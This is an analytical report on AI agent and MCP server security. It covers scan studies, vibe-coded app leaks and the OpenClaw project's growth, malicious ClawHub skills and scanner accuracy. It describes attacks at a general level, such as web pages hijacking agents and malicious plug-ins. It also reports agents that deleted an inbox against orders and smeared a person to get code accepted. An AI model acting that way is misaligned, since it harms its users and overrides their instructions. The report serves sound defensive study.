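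Having many people read the code helps, but they don't find every flaw. Synopsys, a company that sold security tools, cites a Purdue University study in which open-source communities regularly patched faster than makers of proprietary software. curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world and has had five outside audits, but its October 2026 release still came with 24 newly published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026. In June, AISLE (2026) had announced the oldest flaw ever reported in curl, which all the earlier readers had missed.

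AI makes it easy to add readers, but they are not independent of each other. Stenberg notes that people running the same tools send curl the same findings. If a model misses a certain kind of mistake, running it 500 times may reveal little more than running it once.

Little-used projects have always had the fewest readers. Robinson estimates that before the surge, a popular project received two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects no longer have anyone to receive a report. Synopsys reviewed more than 1,500 codebases from companies and other organisations and found that 91% relied on open-source components with no development activity in the previous two years.

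Cheap scanning could change this, since the maintainer of an obscure MCP server can now have a model read all the code for a few dollars, though an attacker can do the same. Anthropic's free service is meant for critical projects, so most small ones would have to arrange their own scans. Their maintainers would still need to spend evenings checking the findings and fixing the code.

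## What measurements of deployed agents and tools show

Several research teams have scanned released MCP servers, many of them built by individuals, and found many flaws. The causes of these flaws are much less clear, because nobody recorded how much money or how many competitors each builder had.

### Servers without a login

Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, and others run on the internet, where strangers can reach them. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources for internet-facing servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414 by sending them hostile requests. The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports, so at most 16% of the tested servers had a flaw that Padilla confirmed by hand. One server put users' search terms straight into a database query, so a crafted search returned far more than it should have. Another would fetch any web address, apparently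 including an internal one that gives out cloud passwords.

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way for people to log in and give a program limited access to their accounts. But the study excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, so this figure probably overstates the share of all servers that lack OAuth.

A server without OAuth may have other protection, such as a secret key. In the one round of scanning where Padilla counted unprotected servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, checked 7,973 live servers and found that 30% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key instead, and 41% were open to anyone.

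Some servers don't need a login because their contents are public, like a train timetable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of servers without a login. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one held more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had forgotten to require a login. The researchers don't give their sample size, so readers can't work out how common such cases are.

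Servers that use OAuth can also be insecure. The same team tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. On 96.6% of the servers, the controls on which programs could register were too weak. On some, an attacker could register a program with the attacker's own return address, persuade a user to approve it and receive the code that gives access to the user's account. The test required servers that let programs register automatically, so the results may not apply to other OAuth servers. Still, a developer with no security training could add an OAuth login and get much less protection than expected.

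Padilla does not attribute the missing logins to negligence. MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system blocks outside access, and the usual set-up command still produced an internet server without a login. A scan can't show whether a builder who accepted that default was racing a rival, short of time or unaware of the problem.

According to Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, the largest revision of MCP so far came out on 28 July 2026, four days after Padilla's last scan, and built in OAuth-based authorisation. Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that the revision also leaves more of the enforcement to individual developers. That would be harder for a two-person company than for one with a security team.

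### Why servers disappear

Of the 464 servers Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone on 24 July. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers release servers "at the pace of a weekend project", without a security review.

But the paper offers more innocent explanations for the disappearances. A developer may have closed a laptop, or a hosting company may have restarted a free service. Some developers also use automated systems that start a server, run tests on it and remove it, so a disappearance can be evidence of testing rather than haste.

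Some of the change may come from the scanning. Between 18 and 21 July the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the list of addresses to check grew by only 13%. Three days later the number of confirmed servers fell to 296, although the list had grown again. The real number of servers probably did not change that much in a week.

The most dangerous servers were less likely to disappear than the rest. Padilla rated 41 of the 464 as critical, and nine of those (22%) had gone by the next scan, compared with 43% of the others. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a short life were a sign of carelessness. A server that exists for only an afternoon also gives attackers little time to find it. To show that builders rushed, a researcher would need to know when each one started work and what checks they ran before release.

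### How the method changes the answer

Other studies of MCP servers' source code have produced widely different results. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran code scanners on 222 Python servers and flagged at least one weakness in 191. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the official MCP registry, cites two earlier studies that found far lower rates. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, describes a fourth study, in which researchers ran the servers' tools with hostile inputs.

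| Method | Sample | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Search of registry entries, focused on naming attacks and descriptions | 67,057 entries | 1.2% (833 servers) |
| Code scan for general vulnerabilities | 1,899 servers | 7.2% |
| Running the tools with hostile inputs | 273 servers | 43% (118 servers) |
| Several code scanners, counting any recognised weakness | 222 servers | 86% (191 servers) |

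A code scanner flags patterns that could be dangerous, such as a tool that passes text to the operating system, whether or not an attacker can exploit them. The researchers who ran the tools used a stricter test, looking for tools that broke their own stated limits, for example by reading a file outside the one folder they claimed to use. However, Divya notes that the researchers did not confirm that an attacker could exploit every installed copy.

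The four rates range from alarming to reassuring. None of them shows that small developers are more careless than others, because that would require running the same scanner on large companies' servers or on software unrelated to agents.

### What maintainers do with a report

Maintainers' responses to reported flaws leave a public record. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. Maintainers treated 33 as urgent and fixed another eight with lower priority. They replied to nine reports without fixing the problem and ignored three.

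The fixes took 37 days on average, which Shi and colleagues call slow, but large browser publishers took 100 days in Jo's data. The comparison is rough because browsers are far more complicated, and because Jo counted from a private report while Shi and colleagues counted from when the flaw became public. The 37-day average also leaves out unfixed flaws, which had been public for 92 days on average when the researchers stopped counting.

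An average fix changed about 200 lines of code across three files, which is a lot of work for a volunteer. Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

About a third of the vulnerabilities came from issues filed against 100 popular servers, and the rest came from a public catalogue, which tends to cover software people care about, so obscure servers probably do worse. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, a 2025 survey of MCP projects, classed 41% as active in the previous 90 days and 22% as untouched for over a year. The protocol was only ten months old when the paper first appeared in September 2025, so if the count dates from then, the 22% can't all be real MCP servers.

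### Apps made by people who don't write software

AI coding tools such as Lovable and Replit let people create an app by describing it. In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with four such services, about 5,000 of which (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* confirmed several cases, including financial information from a Brazilian bank and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with its customers. Red Access also described a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations.

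Some of the services made new apps public by default. Search engines then indexed many of the apps, so a stranger could come across them without looking for a security flaw.

The companies behind the tools objected. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and that it is "expected behavior" for visitors to be able to open a public app. He complained that Red Access gave Replit only 24 hours' notice. Lovable and Base44 said they had not received the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

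These are fair objections to the larger number. The creators of most of the 380,000 items may have wanted them public, and the scan didn't count private apps, so it cannot show what share of all apps leak. The objections are weaker for the 5,000. A hospital is unlikely to have chosen to publish its patients' complaints, even if an employee chose the setting that made them public.

Neither competition nor a lack of cash explains these leaks very well. Many of the creators were employees making tools for use at work, so they had no product to sell and no rival to beat. Some of their employers, such as a bank, could easily have paid for a check, but the creators didn't know one was needed. Competition among the coding services may still have played a part, if they made apps public by default so that they would be easier to share. Axios doesn't report why they chose those settings.

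### What large developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 prominent agents, comes closest to comparing developers. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on each agent in eight areas of safety, such as protection against harmful actions and third-party testing. They found information in all eight areas for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

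The index can't show whether richer developers test more, because it contains almost no small builders. An agent qualified only if it had heavy search traffic or at least 20,000 GitHub stars, or if its developer was worth $1 billion or belonged to a short list of leading AI companies. It also had to be a general-purpose product. The founders' refund agent would meet neither requirement. Moonshot AI, at the bottom of the ranking, trains its own models and isn't comparable to a two-person company.

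Even within the index, a developer's wealth is a poor predictor of how much it discloses. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety fields for agents sold to businesses, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. The business group includes products from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. Companies that sell to businesses mostly publish security certificates instead, and some may show test results to customers privately.

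The index also measures what developers disclose, not how much they test. Its compilers used public documents and ran no tests of their own. They invited all 30 developers to correct their entries, but only four sent substantial comments, so a developer with a blank field may still have done a good deal of testing. A company that expects questions from regulators and journalists has more reason to publish, so the gap between Claude Code and Manus may reflect that pressure as much as any difference in care.

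### Failures at companies that can afford to test

Amazon's record in 2026 suggests that lack of money is not the only reason developers release unsafe agent tools. Its AWS API MCP Server lets an agent manage a customer's account on Amazon's cloud. In March, AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) disclosed a way around the server's limits on which files it could access. In July, AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) described a worse mistake. Customers could give the server a list of forbidden operations, but if it failed to load the necessary data at start-up, it kept running without checking the list.

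A third flaw in the same server followed in October. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported in November that researchers at Alt Security had bypassed some of the server's authentication checks and carried out unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw and told users to upgrade.

Other Amazon products had similar problems. AWS's *CVE-2026-15643* (2026) and *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) describe ways to steal credentials through two more of its MCP servers. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covers flaws in the company's kit for building agents. Amazon also had to fix its Security Agent software, which reviews customers' code for security problems, because attackers might have used it to obtain that code, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026).

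Anthropic, which created MCP, made basic mistakes too. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists three critical flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. In one, the server passed text from the agent to Git commands without checking it, so an attacker who could influence that text could run other commands on the user's computer.

Researchers reported most of these flaws before any known attack, but at Mittwald, an established German web host, the attack came before any report. David (2026) explains in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that someone found a flaw in the company's MCP server, read the session tokens that kept customers logged in and broke into 56 of their projects.

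Amazon publishes a numbered bulletin for each flaw, whereas flaws in small products often go unrecorded. A long list of flaws at Amazon therefore does not mean that the company is more careless than a small builder.

The list does show that having money isn't enough. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, blames the speed at which companies are adopting MCP and told Matthews, "It's hard to get it right when you move so fast." That would fit competition as a cause, but it is the opinion of someone in the security business, and neither Hen nor Matthews compares fast adopters with slow ones. Another possibility is that the teams behind these MCP servers are small and short of time, even though Amazon is rich, because it gives the servers away. And if Spring is right, some flaws would remain however long Amazon tested. That would not fully excuse Amazon, though, because Alt Security's researchers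 say that, after some initial work by hand, AI let them find flaws in three days, and Amazon could have afforded the same search.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have run the same tests on agents or tools from small and large builders and reported the results by builder size. The closest evidence is Padilla's remark that individual developers responded to vulnerability reports less predictably than companies. Some released a fix within 24 hours, some did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned the project though their server was still online. Padilla gives no figures and was still waiting for many replies.

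The study would not be hard to design. Padilla's testing software is free, so a researcher could use it to test pairs of servers that do the same job, one from a company with a security team and one from a small builder. The owners would need to give permission. Matching by job matters because a server that can run commands has more ways to fail than one that looks up the weather. If the researcher also asked each builder about cash and competitors, the results might begin to separate the effects of having little money from the effects of competition. Comparing builders by size alone would not separate them, since small builders tend to have less money and may also have more rivals.

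### Failure rate and total harm

Even if such a study found that small builders' agents fail far more often, those agents could still do less damage in total because so few people use each one. The failure rates below are invented.

| | 1,000 small agents | One large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 each, 50,000 in all | 10 million |
| Chance that a user suffers harm in a year | 2% | 0.05% |
| Users harmed in a year | 1,000 | 5,000 |

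A person choosing between these agents should prefer the large one, which is 40 times safer for each user. A regulator who wants to prevent as much harm as possible would also start with the large one, because it harms more people in total. Halving its failure rate would spare 2,500 people a year, while making all 1,000 small agents perfectly safe would spare 1,000.

The large agent has 200 times as many users as the small ones together, so the small ones would need a failure rate 200 times as high to do as much harm. But at the rates in the table, 5,000 small agents would harm as many people as the large one, and there are already more than 10,000 public MCP servers.

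Averages don't show whether harm comes from many small leaks or a few large ones. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per year of a leak that exposes all its users. The 1,000 small agents would have about ten leaks a year, exposing about 500 people in total. The large agent would have no leak in most years, but a single leak would expose 10 million people. *Plugin4Shell*, from the security firm AIR, reports a flaw that affected all four of the most popular coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. An attacker could replace a trusted plug-in with a malicious one, and the agent would install it without asking the user.

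Small agents can also fail together if they share a component. He et al. list two flaws in the official TypeScript kit that developers use to connect software to MCP. If all 1,000 small agents used the same faulty kit, one attack could reach all 50,000 users, and each of the 1,000 builders would have to install the fix.

Counting users can also badly understate how many people a small agent affects. If the 50 users are shops and each shop holds the records of 5,000 shoppers, one small refund agent can reach 250,000 records. A thousand such agents could reach 250 million records, 25 times the number of people who use the large agent, though many shoppers would appear more than once. Small builders could easily be the bigger problem for leaks of shoppers' records.

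An agent can also gain users much faster than its testing improves. If one of the small agents kept its 2% failure rate as it grew to 10 million users, it would harm 200,000 people a year. Its builder might still be one person, as with OpenClaw, a weekend project that gained a mass audience.

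## OpenClaw: a weekend project that gained a mass audience

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had spent 13 years building a software company, released an AI agent called Clawdbot in November 2025. It ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out by running commands, editing files and calling online services. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a personal experiment with one maintainer, no add-ons and no support for multiple users. The project had no revenue.

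Anthropic asked Steinberger to reconsider the name, a pun on Claude. He changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw two days later, just as the program went viral. Within four days it had gained more than 60,000 stars on GitHub. A star is a bookmark, so the number of stars doesn't measure how many people installed the program.

Steinberger listed 34 security changes to the code in the OpenClaw blog post announcing the new name. He told users that prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry and advised them to use strong models and study the project's security advice. He wrote that the project had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone".

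Outsiders gave blunter warnings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) quotes the security firm Snyk, which had described Clawdbot's command-line access as "one prompt injection away from disaster". In February, Goldman (2026) reported a researcher's advice that the average user might want to stay away for now. China's industry ministry warned about badly configured copies, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel Africa. The project nevertheless had more than 360,000 stars by late April.

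### Who did the security work, and with what money

| Period | Who did the work | Money | Known to be unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Steinberger, joined by volunteers as users arrived | No revenue | No solution to prompt injection; no required review of new skills |
| February 2026 | Volunteers, an outside security adviser and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Sponsorship, including from OpenAI | The project had yet to publish its threat model and code audit |
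| March to May 2026 | Volunteers, a few paid staff, and engineers from NVIDIA and Tencent | Sponsors | Releases depended heavily on Steinberger; some defences were still research |
| From mid-2026 | Six foundation engineers, volunteers and staff from other companies | Donations, the largest from the University of Michigan | Scanners still missed many risky skills |

In February, Steinberger wrote on his personal site, steipete, that people were asking how they could invest and that OpenAI already sponsored the project. He said he could imagine OpenClaw becoming a huge company but did not want to run another company. OpenAI hired him that month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support for OpenClaw under a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

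Turning that support into a team took longer. In late April two faulty releases slowed many installations and left some stuck in repair loops. Steinberger apologised on OpenClaw's blog and admitted that too much of the release, review and support work still depended on him. The trouble came partly from his effort to move optional features out of the main program, a security measure meant to give a compromised package fewer ways to reach users. The move was harder than he expected.

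According to OpenClaw, the foundation did not announce its first full-time staff until around the middle of the year. The security firm Trail of Bits carried out a broad outside audit under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme that began only on 22 June, almost five months after the surge.

### Flaws in the program

The project could fix a single serious flaw quickly. In January, researchers at the firm DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could take control of a visitor's agent. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* says that OpenClaw released a patch in late January, before the details became public on 3 February, and that nobody had confirmed widespread attacks.

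But security reports soon arrived faster than a volunteer project could comfortably handle. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories, or notices of a flaw, by mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the total at 602 a month later.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
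| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

These are only the reports that led to a published notice. Steinberger, writing on OpenClaw's blog, counted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. That is slightly more than curl's overloaded maintainers were receiving in October.

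The project rejected 746 of the reports as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that their senders had rated critical. It was applying its own rules, which are written for agents that each serve one trusted person. If the owner lets strangers use the agent and it obeys them, that doesn't count as a flaw. The design is reasonable, but many owners did not set up their agents that way. Zheng and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, with access keys visible.

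The number of advisories partly reflects how many people were searching the code, so their causes are more informative. Suwansathit and colleagues traced 119 of the advisories to OpenClaw's connections with messaging services. Each of the 15 connections had its own code for deciding whose messages to obey, and a recurring mistake was to identify senders by details they could change. That weakness would hardly matter while only its author was messaging the agent.

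Users have reported similar problems. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) found 162 posts about concrete security concerns among more than 25,000 on Reddit. The researchers also examined 180 security issues on GitHub, 137 of which the project had closed. Poor access control and leaks of sensitive data were among the most common complaints, though the researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit each one.

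### Agents that went against their owners' wishes

Some agents did damage without any attacker. In one widely reported case, an agent deleted its owner's entire inbox after being told not to delete any emails. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent had shortened a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and the instruction was in the part it dropped. A code review might not have revealed this fault, and a short test would not have triggered it.

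In February, Willison (2026) described an agent that publicly attacked someone's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code. Willison asked people running OpenClaw or similar programs not to let their agents do this.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, reported serious failures. Steinberger objected that the researchers had given the agents broad command access and turned off the safeguards, and the paper later acknowledged that the safeguards were off. But the experiment does resemble some real use, because some ordinary users turn off the safeguards too. In a later post on its blog, the OpenClaw project conceded that approval requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, so after a few minutes people switch them off to let the work continue.

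### Malware in the skill marketplace

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, opened around the time of the project's last name change. Skills could be published there without review, and within days people were using it to spread malware. The security firm Koi checked 2,857 skills and judged 341 (12%) malicious. The number of malicious skills found rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened.

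iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that 335 of the first 341 appeared to come from a single source. The 12% figure therefore says little about how many skill authors were dishonest, but it does show how much of an unreviewed marketplace one attacker can fill. One very popular skill, called "Twitter", told users to install a component that downloaded password-stealing malware. VirusTotal (2026) notes that many skills ask users to paste in a command or download a program during set-up, so a malicious request does not look unusual.

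Other skills were just carelessly written. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability.

In February the project began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, blocking those that VirusTotal judged malicious and putting a warning on suspicious ones. When OpenClaw announced the scans on its blog, it said they were "not a silver bullet" and that a skill with a clean result could still be unsafe.

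### What the scanners agreed on

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills on ClawHub on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, but only about 3,000 more by mid-July. In June, 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills with readable files, 85% contained text suggesting a sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network. The researchers had not validated the rules that detected this text, and many useful skills need such abilities, so the 85% figure is better evidence of how much there was to review than of how many skills were dangerous.

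By June, ClawHub displayed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, an AI model and a static analysis tool. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. The AI model was the only one to flag 15,874. Most flags meant "suspicious", and the AI model classified only one skill as malicious.

To see which scanner was right, two experienced reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised any concern that deserved human attention, whether or not it looked malicious. After settling their disagreements, they had flagged 69.

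| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flags it caught | Share of its own flags the reviewers shared |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages describe the 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware, so a low score on a broader test doesn't mean it detects malware badly. But a user who sees only a clean result can't tell which risks the scanner looked for.

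False alarms also took up staff time. In one month, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scans had wrongly marked as suspicious. OpenClaw has since added a scanner from Tencent, according to its blog index. The new scanner may catch more bad skills, but someone will also have to handle its mistakes.

### Helpers and attackers arrived together

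OpenClaw's popularity brought it help that an unknown project could not have attracted. By late April it had more than 1,800 contributors. NVIDIA and Microsoft had reason to make it safer because they were building products on it, as did Tencent, which had assigned full-time maintainers. Security firms looked for flaws in the code for free, partly because finding one in a famous program is good publicity. Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* in mid-February that millions of people were running OpenClaw while very few were auditing it.

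Some offers of help were a problem. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* describes people who copied others' proposed changes to collect badges for accepted work, because the maintainers treated those badges as a sign of trust. The xz attacker also built a record of contributions before abusing it.

A single source apparently uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in a few days at most, while the project needed months to hire staff and arrange a broad outside audit. The danger was therefore greatest for users who joined in the first weeks, when they had the least protection.

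### Rivalry, attention or lack of staff

Steinberger built the program because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed, and he had no sales to protect, so commercial rivalry does not explain the first release. Releasing an experiment with little testing was reasonable while hardly anyone used it.

Rivals appeared after the surge, and some advertised better security. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 products derived from OpenClaw and found that they mostly changed its security, how the agent runs and where it is hosted. The founder of one rival, ai.com, promised an easy version with hardened security, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name. Competition may have encouraged sellers to promise safety, but customers could not check those promises.

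Attention is a more plausible motive for releasing quickly than money. Steinberger wrote that he wanted to have fun and inspire people, and each new feature gave users something to try. Users also pushed for convenience, and the maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on what the agent could access brought complaints. Developers who want to keep their users can face this pressure even if they have no competitors and charge nothing.

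A shortage of staff best explains what happened after January. Code changes rose from 2,151 in December to 16,832 in May, more than 540 a day. AI tools had made code easy to write, but the project still needed people who could decide whether a change was safe. Sponsors and willing investors did not quickly end the shortage, because new maintainers had to learn the code and earn Steinberger's trust. Low liability may also have contributed, as in other open-source projects.

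One project cannot show how much each of these causes mattered, because OpenClaw's users, money, staff and scrutiny all increased within a few months, and there is no slower-growing version to compare it with. It is also a very unusual case, known to the public only because it succeeded. Most agents built as weekend projects never attract a sponsor or a team of outside testers.

### Growth that no test plan could foresee

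The release-date formula shows why sudden growth is hard to prepare for. If an agent's user base grows a thousandfold and the expected harm rises in proportion, the best testing time increases by ln(1,000)/k. With k at 1, that is 6.9 more months, provided the builder loses no more from a delay than before.

Builders cannot know before release that a project will gain a mass audience. Suppose a project will probably have 100 users but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of gaining a million. The expected number of users is then about 200. Doubling the expected harm adds only ln 2, or 0.7, months to the best testing time, so a careful builder would test for about three extra weeks and still be unprepared if the million users came. By the rule of three, even a long run of clean tests could not rule out a rare fault.

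Builders can protect themselves better by controlling how fast the risk grows. The refund agent's founders, for example, could start with a few shops. Someone who releases a free program can't stop people from downloading it, but can leave its most dangerous abilities switched off and limit what goes into the official marketplace.

Such a limit would have slowed ClawHub greatly. Of the skills still listed in June, 26,229 dated from March. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken about 4,400 hours, or a month's work for 27 full-time reviewers. With only a few volunteers to read new skills, most authors would have waited many months to be listed.

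## Moving the cost of safety to platforms and model suppliers

Most small builders depend on larger companies. One rents them the base model, another hosts the agent, and a third may run the marketplace where users find it. If one of these companies builds a test that 10,000 builders can use, each builder's share of the cost is tiny. The company can also add safeguards that protect the customers of builders who never test.

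Suppose 10,000 builders each need a $25,000 red-team test, and $20,000 of that price pays for work that is the same for everyone, such as collecting known attacks and writing software to launch them. The other $5,000 pays for checks specific to one product, such as whether a refund agent follows its shop's policy. Suppose also that a platform could do the common work once for $500,000.

| | Each builder tests alone | A platform does the common work |
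|---|---|---|
| Common attacks and software | $200 million | $500,000 |
| Checks on each product | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $250 million | $50.5 million |
| Cost per builder | $25,000 | $5,050 |

The common part falls from $20,000 to $50 per builder, but the remaining $5,000 is still a month's revenue for the founders of the refund agent. No single builder would spend $500,000 to save $20,000, even though builders together would save almost $200 million. A platform can spend that much because it can recover the money through its fees.

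A platform also encounters rare failures much sooner. A builder whose agent runs 200 times a day encounters a one-in-a-million fault about once in 14 years, but a platform that hosts 10,000 such agents encounters it about twice a day and can warn all the builders if it recognises the failure. Recognising it may take information the company doesn't have. For example, a model supplier can see that an agent asked to pay a refund, but not whether the shopper sent the shoes back.

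### Who pays and what gets through

| Form | Who pays | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections in the base model | The supplier, through its usage fees | Common attacks and plainly harmful requests | Mistakes in the builder's tools and settings |
| Private hosting with a required login | The host, and builders who have to open access themselves | Apps and data left open by accident | A login that lets everyone in |
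| Marketplace review | The marketplace, and authors who wait | Known malware and obvious faults | Risks the reviewers don't look for, and later changes |
| Permission limits | Authors who list what a tool needs, and users who approve it | Tools that reach beyond their purpose | Misuse of access the tool needs |
| Shared tests and incident reports | The platform or a group of builders | Failures that have happened elsewhere | Failures peculiar to one product |
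| Staged release with caps | The builder, who gives up early revenue | Large losses from unknown faults | Small losses, and faults that appear only at scale |

Protections in the base model reach the most people because everyone who rents the model gets them automatically. They probably help, since attacks in CAISI's red-teaming contest succeeded far more often against some models than others. But a supplier cannot correct a builder's settings, such as the shared database blamed for the Replit deletion.

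If all 10,000 builders rely on one shared set of tests, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, and some will adjust their agents to pass without making them safer. A platform can keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly. Few builders will volunteer incident reports, because the builder that reports a failure suffers the embarrassment while its competitors learn from it. A platform would therefore have to make reporting a condition of hosting.

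### Closed unless the builder opens it

Supabase hosts databases for many AI-built apps. Until this year, apps could reach a new table in the standard part of a Supabase database as soon as it existed. Developers had to write separate rules for which rows each visitor could read, and if they forgot, strangers could read the whole table. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) explains that Supabase began closing new tables by default for new projects on 30 May and scheduled the same change to existing projects for 30 October. Developers now have to grant access explicitly.

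The change affects builders who may never have looked at the setting. AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to Knight (2026) in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*. But tables that were already open stay open. Scripts and AI coding tools that expect a new table to be reachable will also fail until someone corrects them, and an AI tool that gets the new error might grant access to everyone, which would bring back the old problem.

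Two large AI companies chose opposite defaults for who can open apps made with their builders. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that when researchers at the security firm Claroc published an app with Grok, the AI assistant from SpaceXSI, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. The default in ChatGPT's builder was "Only me". Claroc found 37,571 apps built with Grok, and anyone could open 35,578 of them (95%) without signing in.

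Most of the open Grok apps were harmless games, landing pages and calculators. About one in ten contained internal business or personal data, and Claroc rated roughly 2% as seriously exposed, which would be about 700 apps. Claroc gave no matching count for ChatGPT, so nobody can calculate how many leaks the safer default prevented. Claroc's search may also have found shared apps more easily than private ones. SpaceXSI disputed the conclusions about its publishing process, according to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026).

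The exposed apps included 24 made by staff at SpaceXSI and the social network X. Of the 30 other organisations Claroc identified, 26 had more than 1,000 employees. A safe default would evidently help builders at large organisations, who have colleagues to consult, as well as those working alone.

Requiring a login does not guarantee that data is protected either. Claroc had Grok build a customer list for a four-person sales team, and Grok added sign-in buttons without being asked. But its code made everyone who signed in a member of the team before checking whether they belonged to it. An uninvited visitor could therefore read every record, and the researchers used an uninvited account to edit one customer's record and delete another's.

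### What app stores gained from review

App stores have reviewed other people's software for much longer than agent marketplaces have. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, in *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), studied app installations on 12 million Android devices. Google's Play store, which checks apps, accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of the unwanted ones, meaning malware and other apps that users would not knowingly accept. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of installations but more than 10% of the unwanted ones. An installation from an alternative store was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Play.

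The comparison supports review but may exaggerate its benefit. Dishonest developers whom Google turns away can go to another store, which makes Google's record look better and the other store's worse without reducing the total number of unwanted installations. Two-thirds of those installations also came through the store with the best defences, because it was so large.

Review can burden small developers more than large ones. In November 2023 Google began requiring people who opened a new individual account to have 20 testers use an app for two weeks before its general release, and it later reduced the number to 12. Organisations were exempt. Two weeks is an eighth of the time the refund agent's founders have before their cash runs out, and a developer with no users yet may struggle to find 12 testers. The rule makes small developers try their apps on real people, but those people may not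 notice a security flaw.

Skills and MCP servers are harder to review than ordinary apps because a harmful instruction can look like normal setup advice. ClawHub's scanners missed many risky skills.

### Permissions a tool cannot exceed

A platform can also restrict what tools can do, so that safety depends less on spotting every bad one. MCP servers on a user's computer usually run with all the rights of the program that started them, so a map tool may be able to read private files. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from Android phones. Each server comes with a list of the abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and runs in a sealed container that blocks everything else. The user then approves details such as which folder the server may read and which web address it may contact.

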